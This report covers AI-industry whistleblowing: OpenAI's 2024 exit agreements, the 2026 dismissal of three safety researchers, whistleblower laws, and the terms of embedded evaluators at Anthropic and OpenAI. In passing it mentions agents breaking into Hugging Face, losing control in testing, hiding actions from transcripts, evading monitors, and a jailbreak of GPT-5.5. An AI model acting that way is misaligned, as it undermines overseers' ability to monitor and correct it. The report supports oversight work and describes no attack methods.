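An engineer may remember what an agent did even if the agent has removed it from the transcript. Employees also know things that no transcript records, such as who saw an alert and decided to ignore it. Whether they tell anyone depends partly on what they stand to lose. In 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose their shares in the company if they refused to promise to keep quiet.

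### OpenAI's exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, the company was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to the opinion article *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

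The news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity. But Vox then published company documents with similar terms that carried his signature. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

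Public criticism worked quickly here because it concerned a specific clause that OpenAI could easily delete. The clause had been hard to discover because everyone who signed it helped keep it secret. Existing law did little to protect Kokotajlo, and when he refused to sign, he could not have known that the company would back down.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked developers for four things:

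| Request | How far developers have met it |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of vested equity for such criticism | OpenAI dropped its terms in May 2024. Anthropic promised that October not to use such agreements to block safety warnings. |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Partly met. OpenAI has a hotline that takes anonymous reports. California has required large developers to have an anonymous channel since January 2026, but it leads only to the company itself. |
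| A culture of open criticism, in which staff may discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets | Disputed, particularly at OpenAI. |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No major developer appears to have accepted this. |

The fourth request is limited, because the signatories accepted that employees should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one exists. But a company would still have to let employees decide when that process had failed, and they might publish a secret over a disagreement that the company had considered carefully.

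OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated seven developers in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had done this. Employees can read a published policy without having to ask the legal department for it, which might raise suspicion. But a rating based on documents can't show how a company treats someone who uses the policy.

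### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni studied misaligned behaviour in models and had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

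All three had argued for keeping AI models' reasoning visible. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal that companies should not adopt such designs.

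The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what happened next:

- **Summer:** Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.
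- **During METR's inquiry:** METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' records. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He also argued inside OpenAI that METR might not get enough access.
- **1 September:** The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused".
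- **Later in September:** OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear.
- **About a week later:** OpenAI called them to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

OpenAI said publicly on 9 October that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company also claimed, without giving details, to have found a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's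 *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source for The Information and say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit less visible designs. Korbak says OpenAI was still writing its rules for the METR inquiry while he worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information.

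Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. In September she opened a sensitive message by accident, and says she told the executive within minutes. According to Wang, OpenAI said it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the email, but the spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that OpenAI's first statement accused the three of breaking policies on "accessing and handling" information. The statement of 9 October mentioned only handling. The later statement may simply be shorter, but the public still can't tell what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

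Neither side's account identifies the information OpenAI says the researchers mishandled, or the person who leaked to The Information. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

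### Rule-breaking or retaliation?

Several facts make OpenAI's explanation plausible. Somebody had apparently leaked information, and the company cannot check what its staff told an outsider in disappearing messages. All three researchers had also argued for their views inside OpenAI for months without losing their jobs. Other facts suggest retaliation. OpenAI dismissed three people who wanted more outside scrutiny, soon after an inquiry that had embarrassed it, and it has not said what they did.

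Both explanations could be partly true, because a company can enforce a genuine rule mainly against people it finds inconvenient. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treats other employees who break the same rule. If many of them discuss work on Signal and keep their jobs, the rule alone cannot explain the dismissals. If OpenAI has dismissed people for similar conduct who had no record of criticising the company, its account becomes much stronger. OpenAI could publish the number of such cases without revealing any model designs.

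The effect on other employees does not depend on OpenAI's motive. They know that the company dismissed a man partly over how he talked to auditors, which was part of his job. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang worries that they will not tell auditors "what's really going on". The three have an interest in saying this, and no survey of OpenAI's staff is available to test their claims. But research on organisational silence suggests that people learn from what happens to their colleagues, so the fear is plausible.

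The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers. They would have to address the issues in cases like theirs, including which messaging apps staff may use, who can approve a document for sharing, and what to do when an urgent question comes up before there is a policy on it.

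Wang says OpenAI's leaders told her former colleagues and others that they strongly agreed with the letter, and the company's research leaders have publicly supported keeping models' reasoning visible. So the dispute may be more about who is allowed to pursue that goal with outsiders than about the goal itself.

### Other disputed dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed a researcher over an alleged leak before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Aschenbrenner has also said OpenAI had earlier given him a warning for sending the board a memo about the company's weak security.

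In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, says he complained repeatedly that the company was neglecting safety while developing its Grok chatbot. He alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

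These cases don't show how often AI developers retaliate. Safety staff raise concerns as part of their job, so almost any dismissal of a safety researcher will follow some complaint. Someone dismissed for poor work may believe that the complaint was the reason. But people who accept a settlement or want another job in the industry may never speak publicly. A better measure would compare the dismissal rate of employees who had raised serious concerns with that of similar colleagues who had not, but only the companies have the records to calculate it.

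### Going public

An employee can raise a concern without being punished and still change nothing. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time, and they did not act on the warnings. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter in August.

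Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out. He told The Wall Street Journal that the report had shocked him. He used his resignation to warn the public that some people in the field saw a real chance that the AI they were building would kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

Coxon combined what Hirschman calls exit and voice by leaving Anthropic and also speaking out. Giving up his shares probably made him more credible, because he no longer stood to gain from the company's growth. But leaving also meant he could no longer see from the inside what Anthropic was doing. Because his warning was about the industry's general direction, he could give it without revealing secrets, but it gave regulators no specific fault to investigate. Unlike Coxon, the two OpenAI employees had a specific fault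 to report but almost no audience.

Employees can also speak as a group. In July 2026, staff at major AI developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed it. Wang also signed, but so many others did that her signature alone can hardly explain her dismissal. In September, after Coxon's resignation, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of pacing. The letter may have influenced them, although the break-ins of that summer would have put pressure on them anyway.

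A joint letter signed by 394 people protects each of them, because a company can't easily dismiss them all. This works for opinions that many employees share, but it is much less useful for a fault that only three people know about, because the company can guess who revealed it.

Even senior employees may think mild public criticism is risky. In October 2025, a small non-profit called Encode accused OpenAI of using its legal battle with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, began his comment with "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and then said "this doesn't seem great", Fortune (2025) reports.

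### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some employees of AI developers since January 2026. It bars developers from punishing them for making a protected report and from using a contract or policy to prevent one. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The US Congress is considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

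| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
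| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or the authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people with authority inside the company |
| Remedies | Court orders against the developer and payment of legal fees | Set by each country, with a presumption that punishment after a report was retaliation | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

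SB 53 makes a retaliation case easier to win. An employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also send monthly updates to an employee who files an anonymous internal report, and tell their officers and directors about such reports at least every quarter. The monthly updates address one of the main complaints in the hospital surveys, that people never hear what happened to their reports.

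The main criticism of SB 53 is that it covers too few people. An early draft included contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law covers only employees who work on serious risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An engineer who maintains the servers may be the first to notice an agent using them without permission, but might not qualify for protection because the job doesn't include assessing such risks.

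California's general whistleblower law protects ordinary employees who report a suspected breach of any law to the authorities or a supervisor, so "illusion" is too strong. The server engineer could rely on this law to report that a developer had broken SB 53, for example by ignoring the safety framework that the developer has to publish. The narrow definition matters most when a danger involves no breach of the law.

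SB 53 also covers such dangers only if they meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. An employee who had foreseen only the break-in at Hugging Face, which killed nobody, might therefore have had no protection under this part of the law. New York's general law is broader, because it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

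EU law protects employees only when they report breaches of the law, but this covers many dangers because the AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that knows about a serious danger and ignores it is therefore probably breaking the Act. The law also protects people who go public if the authorities have not acted in time, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco could use the European AI Office's anonymous reporting tool, but if fired, probably could not rely on a European court to get the job back.

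None of the American provisions clearly protects Korbak and Balesni's conversations with Greenblatt, because METR and Redwood Research are private organisations. The provisions would be more likely to protect the two employees' arguments inside OpenAI about less visible designs, if they reasonably believed that the danger was catastrophic. They would then have to show that these arguments contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would try to prove that it would have dismissed them over the messages anyway.

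### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees who reasonably believe that something is wrong, even if they turn out to be mistaken. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them. An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department took too long to decide.

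In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say this version extends protection to contractors, although The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reads the original bill as already covering them. In late September, Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November.

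Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither bill brings the protections into law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies. The proposal has supporters in both parties, so it could still pass under the new majority, but it will have to compete with many other bills.

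The bill offers no rewards, so it would do little for people whose main fear is losing equity. Kokotajlo risked losing more than the average SEC whistleblower award in 2025. Double back pay helps someone who depends on a salary, but at a fast-growing AI company an employee's unvested shares may be worth far more. Including those shares in damages could matter more than doubling the back pay, if a court would do so.

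### The case for secrecy

AI developers have good reasons to restrict what employees tell outsiders. A competitor could copy a valuable design from a short description, and foreign spies may try to recruit staff. In September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats. Banks said America's adversaries were working to steal its most sensitive technology (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). The Free Press Journal reports that, shortly before the dismissals, a man was arrested on suspicion of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

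Leaks can also make AI less safe. Pachocki feared that the industry would race to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. News that a leading developer had gained an advantage from such a design would encourage its competitors to try it. The dismissed researchers seem to share this worry, since they say the leak damaged their efforts to prevent that race. Staff who expect their internal messages to appear in the press may also stop putting doubts in writing, which makes it harder for managers to learn about problems.

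These arguments are strong when an employee wants to tell journalists about a model's design, but much weaker when the employee wants to tell a regulator about a danger. An employee could report that a new model hides most of its reasoning and that the company has no other reliable way to monitor it without explaining how the model works. Anthropic's agreement with METR makes a similar distinction by letting employees share most information with METR's staff but excluding categories such as model architecture.

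This distinction fails when the design itself is the danger, because someone has to examine the design to judge whether the employee is right. A 2016 federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of the law. California also exempts reports by employees covered by SB 53 from its public records law. But a regulator still needs technical experts and secure computers to handle a report that contains trade secrets.

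California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, shows why a regulator might need employees' help. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the suit singles it out for something every major developer has found. No court has yet decided who is right. If the state's account is accurate, an employee could have told the attorney general about the other incidents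 without revealing anything to OpenAI's competitors.

The security argument also applies to how companies investigate leaks. OpenAI had reason to object to disappearing messages, because it could not find out what its employees had sent. But an employer that asks staff to unlock their personal phones may also see messages to a lawyer or a regulator, and employees who expect this will be less likely to send any. A developer could instead give employees and auditors an approved messaging system that keeps encrypted records, which only an independent third party could open after a suspected leak. With such a system, Korbak and Balesni could have shown what they sent to Greenblatt, and OpenAI would not have needed to check their phones.

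## How much can outside evaluators and critics see and change at AI developers?

The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI both set terms for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer.

The hardest question was who would control publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication on 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). One of them said Anthropic seemed more flexible by 8 October. Anthropic replied that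 this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic's staff can discuss other subjects with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

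METR has the highest of three levels of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the findings |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can make METR redact information, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. For example, if Anthropic redacted the number of times Claude had evaded a monitor, METR could say publicly that it disagreed, and a journalist or legislator could then press Anthropic for the missing information.

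SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. Requiring approval is reasonable when a new evaluator might misread a test result. But Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company until then.

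### METR's report on acceleration

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI research. A large speedup could lead to AI systems with dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders have little evidence about the size of any speedup, because most of the research takes place inside AI companies and some of the models involved are unreleased.

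METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training methods, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. The interviews had a broad scope agreed in advance that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered it too sensitive. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main findings:

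- Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress in one year, at the earlier rate.
- METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.
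- Most of the present acceleration probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.
- METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. This estimate came partly from informal Slack polls. Even a twelvefold increase in each person's productivity would not necessarily make the company's models improve 12 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR called the self-reports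 hard to interpret.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted information. It acknowledged that readers could not judge the evidence themselves and had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report.

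These redactions were broader than the October agreement allows. Anthropic could remove any information from the acceleration assessment that was not already public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that this work was separate from the embedded arrangement and began well before it. The report therefore does not test the new terms, but it does show which information the company most wants to protect. If the October agreement's predefined categories cover the same material, the agreement will make little difference to readers.

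McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious argument if METR is right about the danger, because a complete report could make it worse. The argument also suited Anthropic's commercial interests, as the company was about to sell shares to the public.

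There are options between publishing the evidence and hiding it. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. A regulator or a second group of researchers could also read it in confidence and say whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, much like the re-checks in Gujarat.

METR could also compare what Anthropic publishes with what it keeps private. On the same day, METR published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. It had seen both the public and private versions, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody without access to the private version could have established this. For a 2025 review, METR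 had also read the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the redactions.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In a pilot in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their work:

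- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check the alignment of its models after training.
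- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including a list of the questions they could not assess. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even when it supports a conclusion, but it cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

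Information from conversations with employees is more tightly controlled, and Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the on-call team routinely closes alerts without reading them. Apollo could publish this if it found alert logs that showed it. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the assessment. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

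Employees need OpenAI's approval to speak freely to Apollo. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who is not on the list therefore cannot report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but this doesn't help if the assessors need an employee to alert them to a problem in the first place.

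### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told National Public Radio (NPR) that the November terms fall far short of this. She said the scopes were very narrow, only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

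OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says it gives assessors some of the resources its researchers have, such as source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on what each assessment needs.

Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices and their work will be valuable, but that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from the pledge.

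The critics are right about the first phase, because Apollo's staff need the company's permission to talk to employees, who can talk to each other without it. Access to source code is more than many employees need, but it does not replace conversation. An assessor who talked to staff or read their messages could discover that leaders had not heard of a warning sign, such as the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in. A model's training data would be much less likely to reveal this. OpenAI could still meet the pledge in a later phase.

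### The five tests

Applying the five tests of a review to these arrangements gives mixed results.

| Test | Embedded METR team at Anthropic | METR's acceleration assessment | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Pays | METR's donors; developers supply access and free use of models | The same | METR takes no payment; Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work |
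| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews, without the most sensitive topics | Set for each assessor; no internal Slack |
| Controls publication | METR, subject to redactions in narrow categories | METR for its conclusions; Anthropic could redact any non-public evidence | Apollo, subject to redactions and OpenAI's confirmation of what staff say |
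| Checks the fix | METR can examine it but cannot order one | Nobody; METR was measuring speed | Assessors can report a fault but cannot order a fix |

Of the three arrangements, METR's at Anthropic does best on access and publication. All three do badly on selection, because the developer chooses whom to invite and whether to invite them back. None gives the reviewer power over the developer, which would matter less if someone else had that power.

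The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, within six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The test still seems to have led to a repair, but the institute had no way to confirm it, or to delay the release until it could.

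### Are six people enough?

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that this comparison works against Anthropic. Banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined practice. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and says the number of people should grow as the models become more capable.

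Anthropic's own search for break-ins by Claude covered 141,006 test runs. At ten minutes each, six people working 40 hours a week would need almost two years to read them. Evaluators therefore have to use AI to search the records, as METR did at OpenAI with free use of the company's own models. A model may overlook misbehaviour that it would be inclined to commit itself, so an evaluator should use models from more than one developer and read a random sample by hand.

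The same few experts also examine several companies. METR lists ten reviews from between October 2025 and early November 2026 that cover Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, monitoring or risk reports. This helps METR compare the companies and recognise a problem at one that it has already seen at the other. But if METR has a blind spot, its reviews of both companies will share it. Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire are useful partly because they use different methods.

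### Dependence on the developer's goodwill

Money is less of a problem for METR than it was for the auditors in Gujarat, because METR takes no payment from developers and raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Access is harder to replace. An auditor who loses one factory can find another, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and no law requires them to admit METR. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR acknowledged such an effect in its Hugging Face inquiry.

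There is also evidence against capture. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. Anthropic still gave METR more access later in the year, and METR then reported publicly that the August report understated acceleration. If Anthropic had wanted only a flattering reviewer, it would probably have chosen a different one. But outsiders can't see any criticisms that METR softened or left out, so these examples do not show that dependence has no effect.

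Developers depend on evaluators too. Few organisations have the expertise to assess a frontier model, and a refusal by a respected one would embarrass the developer. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. If evaluators all insist on such conditions, a developer cannot simply replace a demanding evaluator with a more accommodating one.

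### Confidentiality

The companies mainly fear that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Some contracts already forbid evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

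The fear has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But an organisation that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an attractive target, and its security has to be as good as theirs.

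A company observer in METR's interviews with staff would protect secrets but make staff less candid. An engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to tell METR so in front of a colleague from the legal department. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Banning METR from working at two companies at once would prevent the comparisons between companies that it can make now. A rule that applied only to individuals might be better, because METR could then use a separate team at each company, although the teams would have to be careful about what they told each other.

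A developer may redact information because it would help a competitor, even when the same information shows how dangerous a model is. At a minimum, the evaluator needs to be free to say when a conclusion depends on redacted evidence. Otherwise, readers cannot distinguish a weak argument from a strong one whose evidence was removed.

### What the law adds

Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, so these developers will no longer be able to avoid review altogether. Mandatory audits can still be inaccurate, as Gujarat's ordinary audit system showed. How well the Illinois audits work will depend heavily on whether developers can choose a lenient auditor and whether anyone re-checks the work.

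California has opted for a registry of AI auditors. A registry could help buyers and regulators compare auditors, especially if those who file false reports are removed, but it does not by itself make anyone hire an auditor or act on an audit.

The European Union's code of practice asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. One of the exceptions is for developers that have looked for such evaluators and found none, so a shortage of evaluators is a legal problem as well as a practical one.

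The White House Accord includes independent evaluation among its four measures. It is voluntary, although President Donald Trump called it "morally binding". It fits on one page and does not specify how the reviews should work, so companies with very different arrangements can all claim to comply. The Accord may still have had some influence, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its assessors.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026 would have reduced what states can require. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes its terms from a leaked text. The draft would have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluations, and so would have cancelled most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. The federal government could have halted the training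 of a dangerous model, but only as follows:

1. The Commerce Secretary would personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington.
2. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work.
3. The judge would decide without deferring to the government's experts.
4. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

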